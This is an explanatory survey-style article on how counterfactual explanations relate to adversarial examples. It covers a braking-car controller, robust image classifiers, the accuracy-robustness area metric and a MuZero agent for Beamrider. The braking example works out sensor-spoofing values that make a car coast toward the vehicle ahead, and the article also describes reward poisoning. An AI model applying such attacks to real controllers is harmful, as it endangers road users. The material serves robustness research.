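# Adversarial counterfactual explanations and robustness testing for reinforcement-learning controllers

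## Learned controllers, adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions earn more. Controllers built this way play video games, drive simulated cars and manage simulated power grids. Most are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights why it acted as it did. Counterfactual explanations show what would have had to differ for a controller to make another decision. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a network gives a different output. Both are found by searching for the smallest change to the input that changes the result, so the same change can help a supervisor understand a controller or cause a car to crash.

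### A controller that brakes

In a simple example, one car follows another. Many times a second, the following car's controller receives an observation made up of two numbers, the car's speed v in metres per second and the gap d to the car in front in metres. The controller has two actions, to brake or to coast. Its policy, the learned rule that maps an observation to an action, is to brake when 0.5v − 0.4d is above 0 and otherwise to coast. A real policy has thousands or millions of learned numbers instead of just 0.5 and 0.4, and it often takes in camera images, but the same definitions apply.

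The observation can differ from the true state of the world. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a controller that cannot observe the true state directly and must act on an observation that depends on it probabilistically. If the radar is off by two metres, the policy uses the wrong distance to the car in front, even though the actual distance hasn't changed.

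Training depends on the reward. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, used a simple one for simulated highways and roundabouts: the car's speed, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, minus a penalty for a collision. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor gamma per step:

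G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose, for illustration, that gamma is 0.9 and the penalty for a collision is 10. A car that coasts at half its speed range and hits the car in front on the third step collects 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × (0.5 − 10), or about −6.7. A car that brakes at once and rolls on, earning 0.3 per step, collects about 0.8 over the same three steps.

If the story stops there, these totals are the Q values of the two actions. An action's Q value is the expected return if the controller takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Q-learning, one standard method, estimates these values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The finished policy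 takes the action with the highest Q value. The braking score can represent the Q value of braking minus that of coasting, so a score near 0 means the two actions look about equally good.

### The smallest change that flips the decision

At v = 20 and d = 30 the score is 10 − 12 = −2, and the car coasts. We want to find the smallest change, delta, that would make the car brake.

On a chart with speed along one axis and the gap along the other, the points where the score equals 0 form a straight line, and the shortest way to a line is at right angles to it. Here that means more speed and less gap, in the proportion 0.5 to 0.4. The length of the step is 2/√(0.5² + 0.4²), about 3.12, and it ends at roughly v = 22.4, d = 28.0. (On the line itself the score is exactly 0, so the controller needs a hair more before it brakes.)

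A person can read that point as an explanation: the car coasted, but at 22.4 m/s with a gap of 28 metres it would have been on the verge of braking. An attacker who can overwrite the sensor readings can use the same point. Sending 22.5 m/s and 28.0 metres raises the score to 0.05, and the car brakes on an open road with traffic behind it. The reverse attack is worse. At 20 m/s with a gap of only 20 metres, the score is 2 and the car correctly brakes. False readings of 17.5 m/s and 22.0 metres lower the score to −0.05, and the car coasts towards the vehicle ahead.

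Counterfactual explanations of this kind entered machine learning through law. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted an explanation that a company could give to someone rejected by an automated system without disclosing the system's inner workings. Their example is a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. On their account, an ideal explanation changes values such as income as little as possible.

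Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, compared this with the definition of an adversarial example and found that both describe the same optimisation problem. Given an input x with output y, the problem is to find the x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ differs from y. For a policy π and an observation o, this means finding the smallest delta such that π(o + delta) ≠ π(o). The target can be any other action or a particular one. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, extended the comparison to the algorithms. They identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions, and checked those bounds on several real data sets.

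### Units, distances and the search itself

Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured. Switching the speedometer to kilometres per hour and reducing the policy's weight on speed to match leaves the car's behaviour unchanged, but it moves the nearest boundary point because one unit now represents a much smaller change in speed. Measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes (L1) instead of the straight-line distance (L2) also moves that point.

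| Distance measure | Speed in m/s | Speed in km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (L2) | 22.4 m/s, 28.0 m | 20.4 m/s, 25.5 m |
| Sum of changes (L1) | 24.0 m/s, 30.0 m | 20.0 m/s, 25.0 m |

(All speeds are converted back to m/s for comparison.) Under L1, only one input changes, and the units alone determine which one. Depending on the units, a supervisor would be told that the car didn't brake because it was going too slowly or because the gap was too wide.

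Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with real data. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades and searched for the input changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. For one student with an exam score of 30.5 and a grade-point average of 3.3, the L2 search on the raw numbers returned 31.2 and 4.4. After they divided each variable by its standard deviation, the search returned an exam score of 33.0 and the same grade-point average. In the raw version, they also had to restrict the race variable to 0 or 1, because the unrestricted search had returned values such as 2.02. For a second task, on diabetes risk, they chose L1 because it tends to change only a few variables, and answers with one or two changes are easier to put into a sentence.

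The input elements of an image all have the same unit, so scaling is less of a problem, but the L2 length of a perturbation still grows with the number of pixels, even when each pixel changes only slightly. Root-mean-squared error (RMSE) corrects for this by dividing the L2 length by the square root of the number of input elements. In the braking example, the RMSE is 3.12/√2, or about 2.2.

A large network's decision boundary is not a simple straight line, so the closest point on it can't be found by dropping a perpendicular. The usual method is gradient-based search. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each input element. The search takes a small step in the direction that favours the wanted action, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the action flips. For the braking rule, the gradient is (0.5, −0.4) everywhere, so moving in one straight line is enough. In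 a network, the gradient changes from place to place, and the search can stop at a flip that is close but not the closest.

Wachter and colleagues searched for a small change to the input that produces a new output by minimising λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). They raised the weight λ until the output was near enough to the target, and restarted from several random points to lower the risk of a poor answer. When Samadi and colleagues lowered λ from 0.99 to 0.1 for one of their highway controllers, the changes shrank, but the share of them that produced the wanted action fell from 97 to 22 per cent.

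### Why the answer looks like noise on an image

The smallest change is easy to read when there are only two inputs, but in a camera image it usually looks like faint static, partly because tiny changes to many pixels add up. A common input for game-playing controllers is a stack of four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose the score were again a weighted sum, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01 and brightness running from 0 to 1. Shifting each pixel by about 0.007 in the direction of its weight would raise the score by 2. This shift is less than two steps on a 256-step grey scale, too small for a person to notice, and a picture of the change alone would show a speckled pattern of increases and decreases.

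Researchers disagree on how far this arithmetic explains real networks. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews the competing accounts. Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples, placed them in improbable regions that neither training nor test data reach. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed this near-linear behaviour instead. Tanay and Griffin showed that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient, and attributed adversarial examples to tilted decision boundaries that lie close to the real data. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the training data contain patterns that predict the label well, but that people do not use and a slight change can destroy. If they are right, the static reflects what the network relies on fairly accurately, but still doesn't help the person who asked for an explanation.

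Freiesleben's own explanation is that training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, images with different labels lie far apart, and there are few labels. The nearest point with another label is therefore probably an image unlike any in the training data, where the network's output is unreliable. He doubts that a better distance measure alone would fix this, because many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals and any sensible measure would count them as close. The two remaining remedies are to train the network to withstand small perturbations, so that only visible changes alter its output, and to change the inputs on which the search runs.

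Samadi and colleagues took the second course. Their driving controllers acted on stacked images of the road. For each controller, they trained a much smaller network to imitate it from 24 numbers, the positions and speeds of the vehicles, and ran Wachter's search on those numbers. To turn "Faster" into "Left", the search moved the car in front closer, a change any driver can understand. Because the smaller network could be wrong about what the controller would do, they redrew each altered scene as images and checked that the original controller also switched its action. It did so for 87 to 97 per cent of the proposed changes on the highway and 61 to 87 per cent in roundabouts.

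### Explanation or attack

Samadi and colleagues say a good counterfactual should be plausible, so no vehicle may be off the road, and meaningful, which rules out a slight change in the colour of the car ahead. They claim that their method guarantees plausibility. This seems too strong, because the expression they minimise has terms for the target action and the distance but none that keeps vehicles on the road.

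Both demands go back to Wachter and colleagues, who called the smallest perturbation that changes a label "a counterfactual by a different name". They still distinguished adversarial attacks from counterfactual explanations in two ways. Work on attacks used distance measures that spread a change over many variables, but an explanation should change only a few. Adversarial images also seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images, whereas a counterfactual should describe a possible world.

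Browne and Swift reject both grounds. Against the first, they cite Su and colleagues, who got most images misclassified by changing a single pixel. That change is visible and as sparse as possible, yet it explains nothing. Against the second, they point out that adversarial images have still worked after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, so such inputs can occur in the real world. They argue that the difference is whether the input features mean something to a person, as income does and the redness of one pixel does not. An explanation in meaningful terms can discredit a decision and still explain it, as when someone learns that race tipped a hiring decision. They would also accept counterfactuals about a network's internal features if those features matched human concepts, but the evidence they had for this in 2020 was patchy. For example, one unit in an image network responded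 to cats, foxes and cars.

The braking example meets all of these criteria but still works as an attack. It changes two numbers, 22.4 m/s with a gap of 28 metres is ordinary in traffic, and every driver understands speed and gap.

Freiesleben instead distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by misclassification, which only adversarial examples require. He imagines an image classifier that never errs. One can still search for the nearest picture to a 3 that it labels as a 9, but that picture will really be a 9. This classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same thing. He adds a lesser difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be the closest alternative, because a looser one can include an irrelevant change (a different gender on a loan application, say) and make it look like a cause. An attacker only needs to keep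 the change within some limit, and may prefer to go a little past the classification boundary to be safe. He argues that the difference cannot depend on whether the features are meaningful, since researchers have built attacks on tables of meaningful features and sensible counterfactuals for images.

The thought experiment is convincing for classifiers, because a picture of a 3 with some static on it is still a picture of a 3. A controller's output, however, can be judged against either the reading or the true state. Braking is the correct response to a reading of 22.5 m/s and 28 metres, so by the letter of Freiesleben's definition there is no adversarial example. It is a mistake only in the true state, 20 m/s and 30 metres, but that is the comparison that matters, because the car brakes on the real road. Freiesleben concedes that true labels are often costly or unknown, and the equivalent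 for a controller, the best action in that state, is even harder to obtain. In control, the practical difference between a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example is therefore whether the altered observation is shown to a person as hypothetical or fed to the policy as real.

In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that the definition of counterfactual explanations used for classifiers does not transfer directly to reinforcement-learning controllers, because a controller acts in sequence and each action depends on its goals and plans as well as its current input. This may be one reason why Saulières, in his review of more than 250 papers, found that counterfactual methods were still under-represented in work on explaining such controllers.

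### Where tampering can happen

An explanation alters a copy of the observation. An attacker has more places to choose from. Wu and colleagues count five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. With the braking car, the main cases look like this:

- Observations: at 20 m/s the controller receives a gap of 24 metres while the true gap is 30, and it brakes for nothing.
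- Actions: the controller outputs "brake", and someone replaces the command with "coast" before it reaches the brakes.
- Environment: someone alters the world and leaves the sensors alone, so that honest readings lead to the wrong action. The doctored road signs that Freiesleben mentions belong here.
- Training data: someone corrupts the rewards or records from which the controller learns, an attack that goes by the name of poisoning. If the learned weight on the gap came out as 0.6 where it should be 0.4, the car would coast at 20 m/s with only 20 metres to spare, on perfectly accurate readings.

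A threat model states which of these an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the controller. Whether a test is informative depends on the size of the allowed change. If the attacker can shift only the gap reading, and by at most 2 metres, the score moves by at most 0.8. The coasting car, with its score of −2, is then safe for the moment, but a car with a score of −0.5 is not.

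An attacker with full access to the network can compute gradients directly. An attacker who can only submit inputs and observe outputs must either estimate the gradients from many queries or attack a substitute network, and attacks on a substitute often work on the original too. Freiesleben observes that explanation methods tend to assume little access even though explainers usually have full access, while attack methods tend to assume a lot of access even though attackers usually lack full access. A threat model for controllers also has to cover time, since an attacker may spread small changes over many steps and plan their eventual effect.

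## Adversarial explanations of an image classifier

One way to get readable changes instead of static is to train the network so that static no longer affects its output. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, did this for image classifiers, networks that give each picture a score for every class on a fixed list. They then attacked the robust networks and used the altered pictures as explanations, calling them adversarial explanations (AEs). The controller method in the next section builds on this one.

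### Two heatmaps and a chest X-ray

Woods and colleagues began with a criticism of heatmaps, which colour the regions of a picture that supposedly mattered to the output. A heatmap can mark a cat's head without showing whether the ears, the fur or the outline counted. The researchers examined two popular methods, LIME and Grad-CAM. LIME divides the picture into patches, masks some of them, and fits a simple linear model to the effect on the output. Grad-CAM takes gradients at a layer near the network's output and turns them into a smooth map.

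The test case was a network for finding lung nodules, built on a Japanese set of 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which had one marked nodule. The network could output five points per X-ray, and a nodule counted as found if its centre lay within 2.5 cm of any of them. By this measure, the network's sensitivity was 66 per cent.

They reasoned that if a heatmap marks what the network relies on, an adversarial example should mostly alter the marked regions. On the X-ray they published, LIME's patches made no intuitive sense. Grad-CAM marked the high-contrast border of the nodule, which seems reasonable for the network to use. An invisible perturbation completely changed the output, but the regions it altered bore little relation to those either method marked. They concluded that neither method reliably shows the main factors behind a decision.

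One X-ray is weak evidence, and the paper gives no overlap score for the rest of the set. The reasoning also has a gap, because LIME measures the effect of hiding whole patches, whereas an attack searches the whole picture for the smallest combination of changes that reverses the output. Hiding the nodule might reverse the output, and so might adding a faint speckle across the lungs, but there's no reason their maps should match. The mismatch shows only that a doctor looking at either heatmap gets no hint that a faint speckle could reverse the result. *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (2022) later applied the same kind of test to audio as well as images.

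### From attack to explanation

A classifier first computes a raw score y for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into confidences s, positive numbers that add up to 1. The attack starts with a perturbation delta of zero and runs for 450 rounds. In each round, it:

1. adds delta to the picture, clips the result to the valid range of brightness, and runs the network;
2. if the true class still has the highest confidence, pushes delta in the direction that lowers that confidence fastest, with the gradient rescaled to a fixed length;
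3. if another class has overtaken it, records delta if it is the shortest successful one so far, and then shrinks it towards zero.

Shrinking eventually makes the true class the top prediction again, and the pushing restarts. On the braking rule from the previous section, with pushes of half a unit, the seventh push would cross the boundary at a length of 3.5, and shrinking would then trim delta back towards the minimum of 3.12. On the curved boundary of a real network, alternating between pushing and shrinking can also move delta sideways to closer points. Woods and colleagues found that alternating gave smaller perturbations and a better balance between reaching the new output and keeping the distance short than pursuing both at once, as Wachter's search does.

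The boundary was often so close to the picture that crossing it revealed no features, so for explanations they changed the goal to making delta's RMSE exceed a chosen limit, rho. (An RMSE of 1 is the difference between an all-black and an all-white picture.) The algorithm raises a chosen class's confidence until delta reaches the limit, shrinks delta, and repeats. Delta ends up with roughly the shape that raises the confidence most for its size. Lowering the confidence instead gives an explanation against the class.

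They showed this on a photograph of a sandwich, with rho at 0.075. The explanation for "donut" put a hole where the bun had a wrinkle, and the one against "donut" removed the round shape. The explanation for "sandwich" exposed the filling and added the beginnings of lettuce. The explanation for "horse" added legs and turned a textured patch in the corner into a saddle.

These pictures are no longer nearest counterfactuals, because the size of the change is fixed in advance and the decision may flip well before that limit or not at all. Freiesleben's warning about loose counterfactuals applies here, since an algorithm that can flip the decision with a smaller change than the limit allows will also make changes that weren't necessary to flip it.

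### A penalty on sensitivity

On an ordinary network, even an explanation with an RMSE of 0.15 still looks like static. Woods and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

L_adv = ψ/(KN) × Σₖ Σⱼ |∂y_v(k)/∂xⱼ|ᶻ

Here xⱼ is one of the N elements of the input, and y_v(k) is the raw score of class v(k), one of K classes drawn at random for each picture. ψ is the strength of the penalty, and the power z was usually 2. Drawing classes at random saves computation, since penalising all 1,000 classes of a large data set would take 1,000 gradient calculations per picture. One random class worked as well as eight.

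The penalty is inspired by the Lipschitz constraint, which limits the change in a function's output to a constant times the distance between two inputs. Woods and colleagues reduced the sensitivity as far as the classification task allowed, without setting a fixed limit. Their argument starts from a rough bound. If the network behaves linearly near a picture, a raw score can change by at most about the number of input elements times the average change per element times the average gradient. They checked this on a standard network with 150,528 input elements and an average gradient of 0.051. Successful attacks changed each element by about 0.0033, so the bound allows a change of about 25 per score, or 50.7 for the two classes that trade places. The measured change was 26.1, well within the bound.

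Smaller gradients therefore require larger perturbations. In the earlier example with 28,224 pixels, cutting the weights from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the shift needed per pixel from 0.007 to 0.07. That is about 18 steps on the grey scale, which most people would see.

A large change could still be meaningless, but Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offered a reason why it usually isn't. The squared gradient splits into a part that runs along the thin region where real images lie and a part that points out of it. A network needs sensitivity along the region to tell classes apart, so the penalty competes with the classification task there. Sensitivity in the outward directions doesn't help the network classify the training images, so the penalty can remove it with almost no effect on classification. The remaining sensitivity leads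 towards other realistic images. Their experiments on robust networks fit this account, though they acknowledge having no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way.

The penalty acts only at the training pictures, so a network's output can be flat at each of them and still change sharply a tiny distance away. Woods and colleagues made two additions to deal with this. First, they modified the network's basic unit, the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1, which makes a penalty on slopes hard to optimise, so they replaced the corner with a short parabola. At one strong setting of the penalty, this alone raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 56.5 to 78.0 per cent. Second, they used adversarial training, which means attacking the network during training and teaching it to give the attacked pictures their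 original labels.

### What robustness cost

To compare networks by a single number, Woods and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy against the size of the attack. They then took the area between that curve and the accuracy of a naive guess, and called it the accuracy-robustness area (ARA). For each network, they attacked 1,000 correctly classified pictures and recorded the smallest RMSE that caused an error on each. Pictures that the network got wrong without any attack counted as zeros. If the curve falls in a roughly straight line, the area is a triangle:

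ARA ≈ ½ S(A − N)

A is the accuracy on unaltered pictures, N is now the accuracy of the naive guess, and S is the attack size at which the network does no better than guessing.

Woods and colleagues ran their main comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, for which a naive guess is right 10 per cent of the time. They compared their network, trained with both the penalty and adversarial training, with one from Aleksander Madry's group that used adversarial training alone. The Madry network had a clean accuracy of 90.9 per cent and an S of about 0.03, so the triangle gives an area of ½ × 0.03 × 0.809, or 0.0121. The measured area was 0.0124. The network of Woods and colleagues had a lower clean accuracy, 68.4 per cent, but a higher S, about 0.07. The triangle gives 0.0204, and the measured area was 0.0197.

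The second network scores 59 per cent better than the first on ARA. But it misclassifies about 32 in every hundred clean pictures, compared with 9 for the first, and becomes more accurate only when the attack exceeds an RMSE of about 0.013. Most people still can't see a change of that size, so the second network is the better choice if invisible attacks near or above it are likely, and a much worse one if they are rare. ARA alone can't be used to choose between the networks, because it gives every attack size equal weight, however likely each one is.

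The figures for the rival network came from personal communication. When Woods and colleagues trained a network by the same method on their own, smaller design, it reached 87.4 per cent and an ARA of 0.0107, which would make their lead 84 per cent. Their other CIFAR-10 runs show how the trade develops as the penalty gets stronger:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | ARA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 0.0013 |
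| Penalty, ψ = 4 | 92.4% | 0.0039 |
| Penalty, ψ = 30 | 90.2% | 0.0059 |
| Penalty, ψ = 220 | 84.5% | 0.0083 |
| Penalty, ψ = 12,000 | 56.5% | 0.0110 |
| The same with smoothed units | 78.0% | 0.0125 |
| Adversarial training alone | 87.4% | 0.0107 |
| Penalty and adversarial training | 68.4% | 0.0197 |

A light penalty tripled the ARA without reducing accuracy, but penalties that light didn't give readable explanations. At ψ = 220, where accuracy had dropped by almost eight points, many perturbations still looked like random noise. They didn't look like deliberate changes to the object until ψ reached 12,000. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) had more encouraging results in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*. They found interpretable features in lightly robust networks whose accuracy was comparable to that of standard ones, and used those features to locate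 objects in pictures. Using a gradient to locate an object may simply be easier than using it to draw a recognisable one.

On ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes, the best ARA was 0.0053, 2.4 times the 0.0022 that Woods and colleagues calculated for the previous best method, randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input. A standard network had an ARA of 0.0004. Clean accuracy was 42.2 per cent, compared with 65.6 per cent for the standard network of the same type. The phrase "the same level of accuracy on clean data" in the paper's conclusion can only refer to the earlier robust network.

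A loss of 23 points would rule the method out for many uses, including the medical one that the paper opens with. Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, agreed that gradient-based heatmaps often miss the diseased parts of a retina and that robust networks have more interpretable gradients. But they said that robust networks typically lose too much accuracy to be acceptable in clinical practice.

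### Retraining on pictures that people had labelled

Once the altered pictures were legible, Woods and colleagues could ask people to judge them. Their program altered training pictures until the network gave a wrong class a probability 50 percentage points above that of the next most likely class. An annotator then judged whether each picture still showed its original class, no longer did, or was too unclear to call. The researchers added the pictures marked "unchanged" to the training data and trained a network from scratch. Ordinary adversarial training needs no annotator, because its perturbations are small enough that the original label should still be right.

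For CIFAR-10, one annotator labelled 730 pictures and the other 2,107. Both labelled the same 106 pictures and agreed on 72 of them, or 68 per cent. Adding the first annotator's 448 "unchanged" pictures had almost no effect on the ARA, which went from 0.0129 to 0.0128. Adding 1,331 from both annotators raised it to 0.0133, a gain of 3 per cent, and accuracy stayed almost the same. Similar networks varied by only about 0.0001 between runs, so the gain is probably real, but it's small for so much labelling.

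The effect was larger for the X-rays. An annotator labelled 150 altered X-rays and marked 46 as unchanged. Adding these 46 to the training set of 199 enlarged it by 23 per cent and raised the ARA from 0.00057 to 0.00095. To check whether extra pictures alone could explain the gain, the researchers instead added 46 of the 150 at random, regardless of the annotator's labels, and the ARA fell below its original value, to 0.00049.

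The control was easy to beat, however, because the annotator had rejected or doubted about 70 per cent of the pictures from which it was drawn. The comparison therefore mostly shows that bad labels do harm. It doesn't show whether small automatic perturbations, which require no human time, would have worked as well. The test set had only 48 X-rays, and the authors warn that noise may have inflated the result. Two of the paper's authors, both from a department of electrical and computer engineering, did the labelling.

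### Are the explanations more faithful?

An AE has a clear advantage over a heatmap because anyone can test it by feeding the altered picture back into the network. For one CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, the AE for "truck" raised the network's confidence in that class to 0.57. This effect is measured directly, without a linear approximation. The AEs also differed between classes much more than Grad-CAM's maps did. Grad-CAM marked mostly the same regions of this photograph for "cat" and "truck", whereas one AE darkened the cat's body and the other added a truck.

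Interpreting the pictures is less certain. The explanation for "cat" almost erased the cat's face, and Woods and colleagues inferred that the face had lowered the network's confidence in that class, perhaps because it was too small for the network to recognise. But the picture shows only that all the changes together raised the confidence. Isolating the face's effect would require removing only the face.

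No one outside the project judged whether the pictures helped, and the authors said that a study with human operators was still needed. They proposed a second robustness measure as a guide to the quality of explanations. It is the attack size needed to push the true class's confidence below that of a random guess. A network that confuses cars with trucks gets a lower ordinary ARA, even if it recognises vehicles well. To check the new measure, the authors used four networks to make explanations for ten classes from one picture, then chose the most compelling explanation for each class themselves. Seven of the ten they chose came from the network with the highest score.

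*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) provided better evidence by testing gradients on images where it was known which part determined the class. Each image had two blocks stacked in random order, one with a handwritten digit that determined the class and one with a pattern that carried no information. The gradients of robust networks highlighted only the digit, while those of standard networks highlighted both blocks, apparently because the digit appeared in either position across the training images.

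Shah and colleagues also tested whether large gradients mark the pixels that matter, using four ordinary image sets. They trained one network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images that kept only those with the smallest. If large gradients do mark what matters, the first network should be more accurate. It consistently was when the gradients came from robust networks, but it could be much less accurate when they came from standard networks.

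This supports the claim that attacks on robust networks reveal what they use. It also weakens the case against heatmaps, because a plain gradient map passes the test too when the network is robust. Some of the trouble on the chest X-ray may therefore have come from the fragile network that Woods and colleagues were explaining. Gradients of standard networks are a poor guide in any case, because Srinivas and Fleuret showed that one can alter them arbitrarily without affecting accuracy. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites this result as a reason to use a robust classifier to guide image generation.

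Anyone who already has an accurate classifier in use would also have to replace it to get readable AEs, which would then explain the replacement rather than the original. Later methods try to avoid this. *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott et al., 2021) leaves the classifier unchanged and constrains the perturbation with a measure of perceptual similarity.

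Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, explain a standard classifier but measure distance with the internal features of a separate robust network. They search through pictures that an image generator can produce. The search starts with a path from the original picture to a real example of the wanted class, then pulls the far end back towards the original as long as the picture there stays in the wanted class. Zaher and colleagues dispute Browne and Swift's view that no distance measure can separate explanations from attacks. On three image data sets, their method did better than earlier methods that search through a generator's pictures.

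### Attacks that do not follow gradients

Woods and colleagues acknowledged that they had used only gradient-based attacks, which is a serious gap for a defence that works by shrinking gradients. If the network's output is flat around a picture but changes sharply nearby, a gradient search can miss the change and make the network look robust. Rescaling each push to a fixed length helps when gradients are small, but not when they point the wrong way. When they replaced the ReLU with smoothed units, the score on their second robustness measure fell from 0.0347 to 0.0261. They suggested that the ReLU network's score may have been too high because the attack had trouble following its gradients.

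At the time, the evidence on such penalties was mixed. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, wrote that earlier versions had not matched adversarial training but that theirs did. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, later tested a gradient penalty more severely on ImageNet, using AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes some that work without gradients. The attacks could change each input element by up to 4/255. Under attack, the network with the penalty classified 51.58 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 56.12 per cent for the best adversarial training and zero for a standard network. Its clean accuracy was 77.78 per cent, about six points below the standard network's, which was a considerably smaller loss than in 2019.

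The smoothed units are essential. In a smaller network, the penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gave 6.82 per cent accuracy under attack with ReLU units and 30.00 per cent with a smooth alternative. Their penalty acts on the gradient of the training loss instead of the gradient of a random class's score, and their network is a more modern type. The result therefore shows that the general approach is sound, but it doesn't confirm the 2019 ARA figures, which reflect only the best that one gradient-based attack could do.

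Several papers support the link between robustness and readable changes. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, without adversarial training. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that, conversely, training a network to have gradients that make sense to people made it more robust. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) connects robustness and readability through the set of images that a network assigns to a concept. This set has fewer dimensions in more robust networks. In CLIP, a widely used network that matches pictures to text, it is so large that samples for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise.

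More robustness does not always produce better explanations. Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients of increasingly robust networks with those of a generative model, which they used as a stand-in for an ideal classifier. The similarity peaked at a moderate level of robustness, then fell along with accuracy. But Woods and colleagues, judging by eye, had found that their ImageNet explanations kept getting simpler and more coherent as they strengthened the penalty, even when accuracy was down to about 22 per cent.

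Readable gradients also reveal more about the training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that more robust networks generally leak more to attackers trying to reconstruct the training images. For a classifier trained on patients' X-rays, this leakage would be another drawback of making it explainable in this way.

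## A Beamrider agent explained by altered screens

Unlike a classifier, which labels one picture at a time, a controller acts many times a second, and each action affects what it observes next. Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024) extended adversarial explanations to controllers in *Combining AI Control Systems and Human Decision Support via Robustness and Criticality*. They trained an agent, a controller that learns by acting, to play the Atari game Beamrider, then altered its screens to show what would have made it act differently. They wanted a controller to act alone when little could go wrong and call on a person when a mistake would be serious.

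### The game and the agent's model of it

In Beamrider, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, between beams that recede into the distance. Enemy craft approach, and the player has to shoot or dodge them to clear a sector and reach the next. Gridlines scroll towards the ship to give an impression of speed, and the screen displays the current sector number. Neither the gridlines nor the number can damage the ship.

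The agent follows the design of MuZero, a system from 2019 that plans with a model of the game it has learned for itself. A chess program can look ahead because a programmer has given it the rules of chess. MuZero has to work out from experience what its actions do. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, describe its three networks:

- The representation network compresses the recent screens into a latent state, a list of numbers that stands for the current situation.
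- The dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction network takes a latent state and outputs a probability for each action and a value, which is the return expected from there.

To choose an action, the agent computes the latent state for the current screens and then tries out actions in its model. If it tries "left", the dynamics network predicts the next latent state, and the prediction network estimates how good that state is and which actions are worth trying from there. Each trial adds one imagined state to a tree. Guei and colleagues used 18 trials per move when they trained their own MuZero agents on Atari games. After the last trial, the agent computes a new set of action probabilities from the search results and draws its action from them.

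The search has to divide its trials between actions that look good and actions it has barely tried. A standard rule, which Guei and colleagues use in their analysis, is to try next the action with the highest value of

X̄ᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where X̄ᵢ is the average value found so far behind action i, nᵢ is the number of times the search has tried it, and n is the number of trials in total. Suppose that after 18 trials the search has tried "left" nine times with an average of 0.6, and "fire" twice with an average of 0.2. The rule gives about 1.4 for "left" and 1.9 for "fire", so "fire" gets the next trial despite its lower average.

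The agent does all this planning in latent states, without generating the corresponding screens. Its training only requires latent states to support good predictions of rewards, values and actions, so screen details that affect none of these can be lost. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) shows an effect of this in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to get out of a valley. After training, the latent space strongly distorted the real layout of positions and speeds and grouped together states with similar values.

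To find out what the latent states contained, Guei and colleagues trained an additional network, a decoder, to redraw the screen from them. It redrew the stones on a Go board accurately, but in Atari games it blurred or lost small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. The pictures also got worse the further ahead the agent predicted, especially beyond the five steps it was trained to predict.

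The agents still played well. Guei and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging, since an overestimate in one imagined state can cancel an underestimate in another. But averaging did not prevent scores from falling in Breakout and Ms. Pacman when the search ran to thousands of trials per move.

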